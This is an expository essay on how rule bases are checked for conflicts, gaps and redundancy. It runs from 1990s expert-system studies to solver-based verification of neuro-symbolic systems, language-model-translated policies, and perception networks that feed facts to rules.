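| MMU FDIR | fault diagnosis (NASA) | 105 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
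| TAPES | choosing adhesive tape (3M) | 150 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | health care planning (UK) | 350 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | fault diagnosis (Bell Canada) | 550 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 118 anomalies in systems that had already passed their tests, 66 of them in DISPLAN. DISPLAN was also the only system that made much use of rules with variables, and Preece and Shinghal point out that such rules give the writer more ways to make mistakes. One DISPLAN rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another marked every item on the home assessment list as "irrelevant" for homeless patients. "Going home" was on that list, so it received both "no" and "irrelevant" for the same patient, though it could hold only one value.

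The wrong condition in the NASA program, mentioned earlier, was more serious than it looks. The program, MMU FDIR, was meant to detect failures in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters that astronauts wore outside the shuttle. Automatic attitude hold, "aah" in the rules, keeps the astronaut from rotating. The faulty rule was supposed to report when the hold failed to correct a roll in one direction, and to identify side A of the backpack as the suspected source. The rule required "aah off" instead of "aah on", so it could never fire and report that failure.

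The alarm about the Bell Canada rules for three and four warning lamps was false, because the rules worked as long as they stayed in order. It was still a useful warning to whoever edited them next, since nothing in the rule base stated that the order mattered. Preece and Shinghal worked out a version that would be safe in any order, by adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the three-lamp rule, but this would have made the rules more complicated, and the system was left unchanged.

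The 1998 counts don't give a reliable false-alarm rate for the 118 anomalies, because they don't separate errors from harmless anomalies. They may also leave out some of the harmless ones. They list no gaps for DMS1, although COVER had reported one there, the case of the fuse that had not blown.

In their original results, Preece and Shinghal counted how many anomalies of each type had directly revealed an error, and used the counts to rank the types. Anomalies were often errors, with three main exceptions: overlapping rules where the engine preferred the more specific one, loops that the designers wanted, and gaps where the right response was to do nothing. The most useful reports came from the integrity check, which needed the least computation of COVER's three checks. The ranking probably depends on the kind of system, though. A gap is harmless if it means a diagnostic program reports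 nothing when nothing is wrong, but it is a problem if it leaves a car without an instruction at an amber light.

### What testing found in the same program

The SRI study, Rushby and Crow's *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery* (1990), concerned the same NASA program. Rushby and Crow counted 104 rules, 73 of which did little more than list which thrusters should fire for which command. They divided the possible inputs into 11 classes, so that the program should treat all inputs in a class the same way, and then ran thousands of generated cases.

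The program misbehaved in 4 of the 11 classes. When there was no command, it went into an infinite loop. When several commands arrived at once, no rule covered the case, and the program accepted any response from the thrusters as correct. In the other two classes, it reported a failure before it had tested the second side of the backpack, although it then recovered properly. Rushby and Crow also gave it inconsistent inputs, with a thruster missing on side A, and it reported that both sides were good.

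According to the 1998 counts, COVER reported no gap and no circularity in this rule base. It likely reported no gap because of an assumption in the program's documentation that only one command would arrive at a time. If the declarations given to COVER contained the same assumption, several commands at once were not a permitted environment, so COVER had no gap to report. A program that treats silence as "good" always reaches some conclusion, so it may also have no gap in the formal sense.

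Preece dismissed the SRI study as unreliable evidence because it had no control, meaning that nobody knew how many faults the program contained. That is a fair objection to percentages. But the two studies together show fairly directly that a checker and a set of tests can find different errors in the same rules. The comparison is limited evidence, though, because the program was a demonstration prototype that nobody had tested exhaustively. Rushby and Crow also doubted that it was AI software, since it followed a fixed procedure written as rules.

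### Seeded faults, with contradictory results

The Minnesota study is the one that makes rule checking look worst. In *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai describe their method as "life-cycle mutation testing". They seeded plausible faults into a 41-rule system for semiconductor manufacturing, some at the stage of specification, some in the design and some in the finished code. They then compared a simple rule checker with two kinds of manual testing. Function-based testing chooses cases according to what the system is supposed to do, and structure-based testing chooses them so as to exercise each part of the program. These are the shares of faults found:

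| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

There are two good reasons to keep the checker, even though it looks dispensable from this study alone. The first is that the system in the study, with 41 simple rules, was small enough to test exhaustively, and hardly any real system is. Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* cites an analysis of ONCOCIN in which the number of paths through the rules rose from at least 30 to at least 8,163 as the part under study grew from 4 rules to 29. Each path needs a test, and somebody has to know the right answer to each test.

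The second reason is that the Minnesota checker only compared pairs of rules. In *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, Lydiard (1992) had complained that such tools miss contradictions that only emerge when rules work together, which Lydiard thought were bound to be more common and more troublesome. The study is therefore good evidence against a primitive checker but very little evidence about KB-Reducer or COVER. It also gives no figures for how many faults more than one method found, so we can't tell whether the checker added anything to the tests.

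SAIC's experiment compared using checkers with reading the rules, which was the most common way of checking business systems according to a survey of developers. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky seeded faults into two systems for the nuclear power industry and asked groups of developers and domain experts to find them. Groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, took 18% less time, and wrongly reported half as many faults. Groups using VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the seeded faults. Groups using MetaCheck found 69%, but MetaCheck was simulated, so that number is an estimate of what a better checker might achieve. These results imply that people who only read the rules found roughly a third.

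This is also the closest any of the five studies comes to measuring false alarms. It counted the false reports that people made after using the tool, which is the number that matters for a project, though it doesn't show how many useless warnings they had to discard first. SAIC did not compare using the checkers with running test cases.

The Savoie team made that comparison on a real system. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet used GIBUS, a 207-rule program written for the European Space Agency to supervise satellite batteries. A battery that discharges too far can in extreme cases produce hydrogen and destroy the satellite. People with experience of debugging such systems each seeded about 25 plausible faults into a copy of GIBUS, without regard to what the tools could detect. The team then searched the three copies with a consistency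 checker called SACCO, a simple completeness checker, and SYCOJET, which generates test cases.

| Kind of fault | Seeded | Found | Consistency checker | Testing | Completeness checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong symbolic value | 14 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
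| Missing conclusion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| All | 77 | 55 | 30 | 25 | 26 |

Together the tools found 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%. The share ranged from 62% in one copy to 85% in another, so a fourth copy could have come out differently. The two checkers did at least as well as testing here, which contradicts the Minnesota result. Preece and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the systems and partly to the better consistency checker, and admit that size alone probably doesn't explain it. SYCOJET's tests also reached no more than 46% of the rules, because generating more tests would have taken too long on the team's computer. In one copy, the largest set of tests revealed fewer faults than the medium one, and the team could not identify why.

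### How much the tools added to one another

Preece and colleagues considered their main result to be that the three tools were highly complementary. Only one tool found each of 31 faults: the completeness checker alone found 13, testing alone found 10 and the consistency checker alone found 8. Two or more tools found the remaining 24, which is 44% of all the faults detected. (The 1998 comparison puts this overlap at less than 29%, but the detailed results of the original study don't support that figure.)

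"Complementary" is a slightly generous word for this. Suppose that each tool had its own independent chance of finding any given fault: 39% for the consistency checker, 32% for testing and 34% for the completeness checker. The expected share of faults found by at least one of them would be

1 − (0.61 × 0.68 × 0.66) ≈ 0.73,

or 56 faults out of 77. The tools found 55. Overall, they covered for each other about as well as three unrelated methods would by chance. That is still a strong reason to use all three, because any one of them alone would have found 30 faults at most.

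The misses were not random, so we can't extend the calculation and expect a fourth and fifth tool of the same kind to find nearly everything that was left. Of the 22 faults that escaped, 9 were wrong numbers, which neither checker was designed to look for. SYCOJET picked its test values at random, but if a rule contains "X is less than 3" and should contain "X is less than 4", only a test with X between those two numbers will reveal the fault. O'Keefe and O'Leary had warned that some errors may not correspond to any known anomaly. A wrong number is an example, because the rule is still well formed, connects properly to its neighbours, and doesn't contradict anything.

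This is the most worrying result in the five studies for safety, because safety properties often depend on a number, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance. Preece describes a possible remedy, the "Generic Testing Method", which tests each numerical condition at its limit, just on either side of it, and far from it. That takes up to five tests for one condition and up to 125 for a rule with three, so the method's inventor suggested reduced versions. Preece found no evidence that anyone had yet used the method on a real system.

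Other features of the Savoie study made the job easier than it would be in practice. GIBUS had already been validated, so the team treated the original version as correct and used its output as the right answer for every test. Most projects have no validated version to compare against. The team also dismissed as harmless any anomaly that appeared in the original. This was sensible, but it left out of the results the false alarms that an engineer would have had to investigate.

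The time figures have the same limitation. For each copy, a person needed about two hours to interpret the consistency checker's reports, four hours for the completeness checker's and two days for the test results. These figures exclude the time experts would need to supply correct answers or to declare what the rules must never conclude. Two interviews with the space agency's experts, of about four hours each, produced very few such declarations, partly because the experts had forgotten the details by then. The team therefore used only the SACCO checks that depended least on this knowledge. It left out the strongest kind, which searches for contradictions across chains of rules, because nobody could say precisely what counted as a contradiction.

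### Testing against experts

Every test needs correct answers to compare with. Preece calls a set of these a "gold standard" and notes that many fields where people built expert systems had none. Developers could instead treat the opinion of one expert, or the consensus of several, as the gold standard, but this builds the experts' mistakes into the test. Or they could ask independent experts to judge answers from the program and from people, without telling them which were which.

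The MYCIN team chose the blind comparison described earlier, in which the program's 65% narrowly beat the best human score. Blinding kept the judges from being harder or softer on a machine, and including people showed how much the experts disagreed among themselves. Without the human scores, 65% would have looked like a failure. But the judges assessed written recommendations, and nobody had tried the program on a ward. Preece concludes that the evaluation missed flaws that would make MYCIN fail in actual use.

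When there is an accepted standard, the obvious measure is the percentage of cases in which program and expert agree, and this can be badly misleading. The kappa statistic corrects it for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*₀ − *p*c) / (1 − *p*c),

where *p*₀ is the observed share of agreements and *p*c is the share expected by chance. Suppose a program and a doctor each prescribe a certain drug to 10% of patients, and they agree in 90% of cases. By chance alone they would agree in 82% of cases, since both would usually withhold the drug. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The program in this example fails to treat half the patients whom the doctor would treat, which "90% agreement" conceals rather well.

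Another of the methods Preece describes is worse than misleading. Developers score the program and the experts on the same *n* cases, take the average difference, and calculate a confidence interval around it:

average difference ± *t* × *S*/√*n*,

where *S* is the standard deviation of the differences and *t* is roughly 2. If the interval contains zero, they accept the program as valid. Suppose the program scores 5 points below the experts on average and *S* is 20. With 16 cases, the interval runs from about −16 to +6, so the program passes. With 400 cases, it runs from −7 to −3, and the same program fails. This rule rewards developers for testing less. A sound version would set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and require enough cases to exclude anything worse.

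### Which methods to combine

The evidence for combining methods comes mainly from Savoie, with some from the NASA program. An experiment with ONCOCIN also suggests an order in which to use them. Its developers built ScriptGen, a program that generated simulated courses of cancer treatment, each with perhaps 200 values spread over ten visits. Preece reports that when they seeded ten errors suggested by a medical expert, ScriptGen's cases revealed five. Redundant rules could hide an error from these tests. For example, if someone deleted R1 from the original driving rules, a test with a pedestrian at a red light would still yield "stop", because R2 and R5 also produce it. It therefore makes sense to run a checker and deal with redundancy before testing.

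It seems reasonable, then, for a project to start with the checks that take almost no effort, then check across chains of rules where the rules are simple enough, and then test, with special attention to numerical limits. The system still needs a trial in the place where people will use it. Nobody measured this whole sequence. Preece acknowledged that the evidence was thin. The five studies used different checkers on different systems with different faults, so their results can't be pooled, and there were no data on how well formal proof worked. He wanted a much larger experiment with faults modelled on real ones, but expected real faults to be hard to obtain, partly because knowledge engineers did not like to publicise their failures.

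None of these percentages measures how dangerous the missed faults were. The totals count a misspelled attribute and a wrong battery limit as one fault each. A testing approach from 1990 instead ranked faults by seriousness. Testers would first ask experts which actions could cause harm, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock when someone inside might not be wearing a suit, and then work backward through the rules to find inputs that lead to those actions. This seems to me much better suited to checking safety properties than raising the overall percentage of faults found, since a system with 55 of its 77 faults removed can still violate a safety property through any of the remaining 22.

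The Savoie percentages also apply only to faults in the text of a rule base, because all eight Savoie fault classes are mistakes in rules or in the objects they mention. If a neural network classifies a crossing as empty when a pedestrian is on it, the rules are unchanged, and neither checker would have anything to detect. A comparable experiment on a neuro-symbolic system would have to seed wrong concepts as well as wrong rules. Where a language model writes the rules, the seeded faults would also have to resemble that model's mistakes, which may differ from those that experienced programmers thought plausible in the 1990s.

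## Which parts of a neuro-symbolic system can be checked with the same methods?

The symbolic part of a hybrid system is still a rule base, so engineers can check it for conflicts, gaps and redundancy, as they did with expert systems. The tools have improved a lot. Each checker of the 1980s had its own search procedure, but an engineer can now write each check as a logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. It is harder to find out whether the rules are the right ones, especially when a language model wrote them.

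### The old checks as solver queries

A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false statements. It either finds a combination of truth values that makes the formula true, in which case the formula is satisfiable, or proves that no such combination exists.

Take R1 ("if the light is red, then stop") and R4 ("if there is a siren, then go") from the original driving rules. Let *D* stand for the declarations that the light has exactly one colour and the object exactly one value. The query for a conflict is

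*D* ∧ (stop ↔ red) ∧ (go ↔ siren) ∧ stop ∧ go,

where ∧ means "and" and ↔ means "exactly when". The formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns an example, such as a red light, an empty road and a siren. This is one of the conflicts that CHECK missed.

The double arrows are essential. R1 makes a red light sufficient for "stop", but it doesn't forbid "stop" at other times. With one-way arrows, the solver could make both "stop" and "go" true at an amber light with no siren, where neither rule fires, and it would report conflicts that don't exist. The double arrow rules out any conclusion that no rule produces. For all five rules it gives two definitions, which together form *C* (∨ means "or"):

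- stop ↔ red ∨ pedestrian ∨ (red ∧ pedestrian)
- go ↔ (green ∧ no object) ∨ siren

The three checks then look like this, with ¬ for "not":

| Check | Formula | Sign of an anomaly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | *D* ∧ *C* ∧ stop ∧ go | satisfiable | for example red, vehicle, siren |
| Gap | *D* ∧ *C* ∧ ¬stop ∧ ¬go | satisfiable | for example amber, vehicle, no siren |
| Redundancy of R5 | *D* ∧ R1 ∧ R2 ∧ R3 ∧ R4 ∧ red ∧ pedestrian ∧ ¬stop | unsatisfiable | R5 follows from the other rules |

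To list every conflict, the engineer adds a condition that excludes the environment just found and runs the query again. After five conflicts the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves there is no sixth. Chains of rules need no special handling, because each intermediate conclusion only adds another definition. If the engineer replaces "stop ∧ go" with "vehicle ∧ go", the same query finds the collision that remained after the driving rules were repaired.

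In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with the number of statements. But a solver only has to find one example at a time, while KB-Reducer computed every minimal set of inputs for every conclusion. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) points out that chip designers have long used such methods to check whether two designs implement the same function.

An SMT solver also handles numbers and other kinds of data, for which Boeing's KB-Reducer3 had only rules of thumb. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* illustrates this with a park's price list. A senior with $35.40 wants to enter in the low season. Admission with the normal senior discount is $35.75, so the senior seems unable to enter. But visitors may also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount, but $15 of credits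 still lowers the total to about $35.34. The solver found this combination, which two Claude models from 2025 missed. However, an SMT solver sometimes returns "unknown", which an engineer must not count as a pass.

### Defaults and classes

The old checkers assumed that adding a fact never overturns a conclusion. Answer set programming, a rule language with default negation, drops this assumption. Default negation treats a statement as false unless there is evidence for it, so "go, unless something is known to be in the way" is an ordinary rule. An answer set is a set of conclusions that obeys all the rules and contains nothing the rules don't support. Like the double arrows, this excludes unsupported conclusions, but unlike them, it also prevents two conclusions from supporting each other in a circle.

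*A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) describes the usual pattern for answer set programs as generate, define and test. For the driving example, an engineer would write choice rules that generate the 18 environments, add the driving rules, and then add a constraint that discards every answer set that doesn't contain both "stop" and "go". The remaining answer sets are the five conflicts.

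Defaults also allow faults that the 1992 definitions don't cover. The rules "go, unless stopping is required" and "stop, unless going is required" together have two answer sets, one in which the car goes and one in which it stops. Neither contains a contradiction, but the rules don't determine what the car does. Removing a rule can also add conclusions, so a redundancy check has to compare the answer sets with and without the rule. Rader and Russo report that timeouts and poor scaling hold back hybrid systems built on this language, and that more restricted languages tend to run faster. A designer who wants to verify a safety property should therefore probably use defaults only where the domain needs them.

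An ontology is a formal list of classes and relations with constraints on them, for example that every ambulance is a vehicle and that nothing is both a vehicle and a pedestrian. An ontology reasoner derives what follows from these declarations and reports any class that could never have a member. EVA similarly detected that a rule about submarines could contradict a rule about ships. These reasoners usually treat unstated facts as unknown rather than false, so they don't report a missing rule as an inconsistency.

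Ontologies can also filter what a network produces. Chiatti and colleagues discuss networks that predict new facts for a database, such as which drug might treat which disease. A checker can then remove predictions that violate the ontology's constraints on types, the number of links, or their direction. If the network predicts that A is part of B and B is part of A, the checker must remove at least one of the predictions. But if the network predicts the wrong disease for a drug, the prediction passes because a disease is still the right type.

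### Rules that a language model wrote

Clinical guidelines are a good test for automatic translation, because separate medical societies write them and many patients have several illnesses. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. Several agents based on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 translated the recommendations into rules, and the SMT solver Z3 compared the rules in pairs.

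An expert read 565 of the rules against the source and judged 80.1% correct. The most common fault was lost context, which occurred in 63 of 111 cases. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) became a rule without the condition that the patient has diabetes. Other errors included confusing one drug with another and reversing a numerical comparison.

After correcting the rules by hand, Xie and Du found 2,594 conflicting pairs. In 2,442 of these (94%, although their summary gives 90.6%), the conditions only partly overlapped. For example, one rule recommends a drug for diabetics with moderately reduced kidney function, and another forbids it for patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. As with the red light and the siren, neither condition includes the other, but a patient can meet both. Only 37 pairs gave opposite advice for exactly the same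 patients. Some of the other reported conflicts look harmless. One rule tells doctors to avoid the drug metformin below a certain level of kidney function, and another forbids it below a lower level. A doctor might well read these as one policy that gets stricter as kidney function falls.

The solver found far more conflicts than language models alone. On a benchmark of 226 pairs, the pipeline found 90% of the conflicts without manual correction, while GPT-5, the best of the four models tested, found 19%. This comparison favours the pipeline because Xie and Du built the benchmark from its output and then had experts correct it, so conflicts the pipeline never extracted could not appear. Newer models may do better, but the gap is large enough that using a solver seems clearly worthwhile.

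An and colleagues describe the commercial system behind AWS's Automated Reasoning checks. When they applied it to an airline's refund policy, it produced two rules that did not fit together:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

The policy listed denied boarding as an exception in a different section, and the translation had lost the connection. Because the system stores such rules as one-way implications, the conflicting rules together falsely imply that nobody is ever denied boarding on a flight that operates. When a passenger reports being denied boarding on such a flight, the system labels the situation "Impossible". EVA would have prompted the developer to say whether the two facts could occur together before it stored a constraint like this.

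According to AWS, a policy with conflicting rules returns "Impossible" for every request, so somebody will soon notice. A conflict that affects only certain airline passengers is easier to overlook. In the airline study, An and colleagues found that "Impossible" consistently pointed to an inconsistency in the rules, so the verdict was useful for detecting conflicts once a test reached an affected case.

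People then spent several hours revising the airline's rules using such findings. On 62 test questions, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. But only 18 of the answers deserved rejection, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be about 15%. The revisers had also used some of the test questions while revising, and only about a third were new to them.

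Neither study measured what share of translation errors a consistency check catches on its own. Xie and Du corrected the errors before they searched for conflicts, and the airline study combined several kinds of checking. Errors that drop context from a rule are probably the easiest to catch this way, because they make the rule too broad, and a broad rule is more likely to conflict with another. But the check will miss the error if no other rule covers the same case.

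The commercial product runs many of the old checks. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinitionQualityReport* lists conflicting rules, unused variables, values that no rule mentions, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. The search for unused values is essentially CHECK's search for gaps, and it has the same weakness. AWS says the report covers the "completeness" of a policy, but none of its fields lists combinations of inputs that lead to no conclusion. A developer could misread "completeness" here as easily as in KB-Reducer3's reports.

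### Rules for AI agents

Rule sets also govern which tools an AI agent may use. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a procedure, proved correct in the proof language Lean, that determines whether a policy allows a proposed tool call, given the current state and the agent's earlier actions. The guarantee holds only if the formal policy is right and the inputs are trustworthy, so the design requires people to review the policy.

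If a gateway blocks every request that no policy permits, a missing permission leads to a refusal, which is inconvenient but usually safe. An overly broad permission is more dangerous, and the old checks for gaps and conflicts may miss it because it need not contradict another policy or leave any request undecided.

The rules someone checks must also be the rules that control the agent. *VERAFI* places its generated rules in the agent's prompt as guidance, so the agent can ignore them even if a solver has proved them consistent. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) translates clinical guidelines into logic so that experts can find contradictions and gaps, but the application works from an English version, so the experts are checking only a copy of the rules it uses. Verifiers in the 1980s had a milder form of this problem when they checked rules without the inference engine.

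In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models formal versions of contract clauses and asked them to reason as a solver would. The models often gave conclusions that looked like the result of formal reasoning but disagreed with what the Z3 solver returned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it reasoned this way, compared with 74.5% when Z3 ran on the model's translations. Higher accuracy is useful but is not a proof, so a safety argument that relies on a solver needs a record that the solver ran.

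### Consistent, complete and wrong

Suppose a language model translates the repaired driving rules and makes one mistake. R7 should read "if the light is green, the object is a vehicle and there is no siren, then stop", but the model writes "go" instead of "stop". Every environment still leads to exactly one conclusion, and for each rule there is still an environment where only that rule gives the conclusion. All three queries therefore find no errors, even though the mistake makes the car drive into the vehicle ahead.

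*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies a related problem, "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness", in which a wrong translation gives the same solver verdict as the correct one on the question at hand. In such cases, checking the translation's form or its agreement with other outputs can't reliably distinguish the two.

Knowledge engineers who misrecorded an expert also produced rules that were well formed but wrong. A language model translating a written policy has the advantage of a source that stays intact, whereas the battery experts in the Savoie study forgot details. But a good engineer would have asked the expert what an unclear sentence meant, while a translation pipeline usually picks one interpretation and continues.

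The mix of errors is probably different too. Language-model pipelines correct many malformed rules automatically before anyone sees them, so misspellings and broken syntax, which the old integrity checks found easily, should be rarer. Unused or duplicate vocabulary is still a problem. An and colleagues' system translates a document piece by piece, then tries to merge variables that mean the same thing. If it misses a pair, a checker won't detect a contradiction between two rules about the same fact, because the rules use different names for it. The rule sets can also be far larger than any in the Savoie or Minnesota studies. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

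Sometimes there is no single correct translation. Wang and colleagues asked two people with training in formal reasoning whether statements followed from contract clauses, contradicted them, or did neither. The two agreed in 81% of cases. When the team relabelled 400 examples from an existing legal dataset by strict logic, 109 labels changed, mostly because the original conclusion depended on an assumption the contract didn't state. Lawyers fill in such assumptions as they read, but a solver can't use them unless somebody makes the legal decision to write them down.

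### Testing the remedies

One remedy is to have several models translate the same text independently, then use a solver to find an input for which two versions give different conclusions. This could catch the wrong numbers that both checkers missed in the Savoie study, because the solver doesn't depend on a random test to hit such an input.

Vernie and Grabmair had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law. Of the 304 pairs of translations similar enough in structure to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Eight models split four to four over whether an exception to the AI Act's ban on certain biometric systems let police use a system that infers race. The split matched a real dispute between the European Commission, in its guidelines, and a civil-society organisation over how to read the exception. Another disagreement arose because one model wrongly required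 both of two conditions when either was enough.

Disagreement is therefore a good reason to call an expert, but agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct. In the same consumer-law provision, two models on opposite sides of the dispute also made the same mistake, which the comparison could not reveal. Suppose each of two translators gets 20% of rules wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of rules, and often in different ways. If half of each translator's errors came from passages that mislead both in the same way, at least 10% of rules would pass the comparison with the same error.

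An and colleagues tested a system that translates chatbot answers to check them against a policy. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in 1,689 decisions, but it also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169. They report the result with agreement required as 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Among the answers the system approved, about one in 18 was wrong. No human reviewed the rules in this test, and all three translations relied on the same rules, so their agreement could not expose a faulty rule.

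*NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares candidate translations of requirements about the order of events and uses the differences to refine them. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strict benchmarks, but 48.43% of the benchmark data had been removed because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. For real driving law, the main obstacle was missing vocabulary. Agreement between translations doesn't help if none of them has a term for a needed concept, such as a fallen tree.

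Another option is to translate a rule back into prose. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this method to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translated each rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver compared the two formal versions. Before repair, they matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. However, if the first translation drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the two formal versions will still match.

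A separate language program compared the original and reconstructed English and flagged about 16% of the matching rules as unrelated or contradictory. This program is unreliable on legal prose, so a small human check is more informative. One team member judged 25 formal rules without knowing the solver's results. One of the 14 rules that had passed contained a minor error, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The method therefore caught three of the four errors in this sample, but it also failed eight faithful rules. Four errors are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

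Automatic repair raised the number of matches from 258 to 378 out of 453 attempts. The language program flagged about 15% of matching rules both before and after repair, so by this rough measure there is no sign that retrying until the two versions agreed made a match less trustworthy.

Test cases can check the rules against outside knowledge, provided a person supplies the expected answers. An and colleagues use a solver to generate situations that the rules allow, and a reviewer decides whether each result is right. The solver can prove what the rules imply for each case, so if the reviewer disagrees with a result, that points to an error in the rules and not in the translation of the question. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that uses customers' own tests to improve a policy. If the model that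 wrote the rules also wrote the expected answers, the tests could repeat its errors.

Expert review remains necessary, and its quality depends heavily on what the expert sees. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), reviewers judged changes to cloud access policies. A tool that computed which requests a policy allows and described them in readable form raised their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. An and colleagues use fixed templates to translate each rule into English for non-experts, because a language model might introduce new errors in the explanation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) describes links from each rule to the original text. These help a reviewer spot a wrong rule, but to find a missing one, the reviewer has to start from the document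 and look for passages that no rule covers.

Nobody is likely to read 1,467 rules with equal care, so for a safety property it makes sense to work backward from the forbidden outcome, as the 1990 testing approach did. A person writes down that outcome without relying on the translated rules, and a solver searches for an input that leads to it. The crude property "never go when there is a vehicle ahead" is enough to expose the error in the mistranslated R7. If the solver proves that no permitted input violates the property, the remaining translation errors can't cause a violation as long as the input facts are true, although they may still produce bad advice. The expert must check the formal property and the list of permitted inputs, which is much less to read than the whole rule base.

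## What goes wrong where a neural network supplies the facts?

A solver can prove that the repaired driving rules never yield "go" when the object is classified as "pedestrian", because R2 then yields "stop" and neither R3 nor R4 can fire. A car with these rules can still run somebody over. If the light is green, no siren is sounding, and the network classifies a pedestrian on the crossing as "none", R3 yields "go". The proof is still correct, because it covers only cases where the network outputs "pedestrian".

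No rule checker would detect such mistakes. The repair makes them a little harder to notice, because every environment now leads to a definite action, including the ones the network reports by mistake.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide the proof about a hybrid program into parts. One part shows that the program is safe if its learned component has a certain property, and other parts must show that the trained network has it. A proof about rules is only the first part. Their example is a car that steers against a crosswind, and even that proof assumes that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. For the driving rules, the matching assumption would be that the network reports a pedestrian whenever there is one, which nobody knows how to write down in terms of pixels.

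### What a 2% miss rate does

The rules determine which misreadings are dangerous. Six permitted environments contain a pedestrian, and the right conclusion in all six is "stop". If the network reads the pedestrian as "none", the conclusion changes to "go" in three of them (at a green light with or without a siren, and at an amber light with a siren). If it reads the pedestrian as a vehicle, the conclusion changes in two, both with a siren. Neither mistake matters at a red light, because R1 stops the car anyway. For a large rule base, a solver can list the dangerous misreadings by searching for pairs of environments that differ in one concept and lead to different actions. The list shows which concepts the network most needs to get right, but it doesn't show how often the network gets them wrong.

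Suppose it misses 2% of pedestrians at green lights, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of at least one miss in 50 encounters is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64.

To bring this down to 1%, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 5,000. By the same reasoning as for the overdoses earlier, the network would have to detect about 15,000 pedestrians in testing without a miss for a tester to be reasonably sure of that.

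Real errors tend to cluster, since conditions such as low sun affect one encounter after another. Say the network misses 0.5% of pedestrians on nine days out of ten and 15.5% on the tenth, when the sun is low. The average is still 2%. With 50 encounters a day, the chance of at least one miss on a randomly chosen day falls to about 30%, but on a day with low sun the car misses about eight people. A test run only in good light would put the miss rate at 0.5%, and checking the rules would not reveal the mistake.

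### Wrong concepts, right answers

In the cases so far, the network has learned the correct meaning of "pedestrian" but sometimes fails to detect one. A network can also learn a wrong meaning and apply it consistently. Researchers had seen this problem in several early hybrid systems, but Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of it in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They define a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true assignment.

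The cause is that people often train such systems on final answers alone. It is easy to record whether a human driver stopped, and expensive to pay someone to mark every red light and pedestrian in the video. A common training method maximises the probability of the recorded answer *y* for an image *x*:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = sum of *p*(*c* | *x*) over all combinations of concepts *c* from which the rules yield *y*.

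Only the total counts. If several combinations lead to "stop", the network gets the same credit for any of them.

R1 and R2 are enough to show the problem. Leave out the other rules, let the car go when neither R1 nor R2 applies, and suppose the network has swapped the two concepts:

| On the road | Correct action | Network reports | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | neither | go |
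| red light only | stop | pedestrian only | stop |
| pedestrian only | stop | red light only | stop |
| both | stop | both | stop |

The action is right in every row. More data of the same kind won't help, since the table already contains every case, and neither will cleaner data or better rules for this task. The swap harms no one as long as the car keeps these rules, although the car will report a red light as its reason for stopping when the reason was a child.

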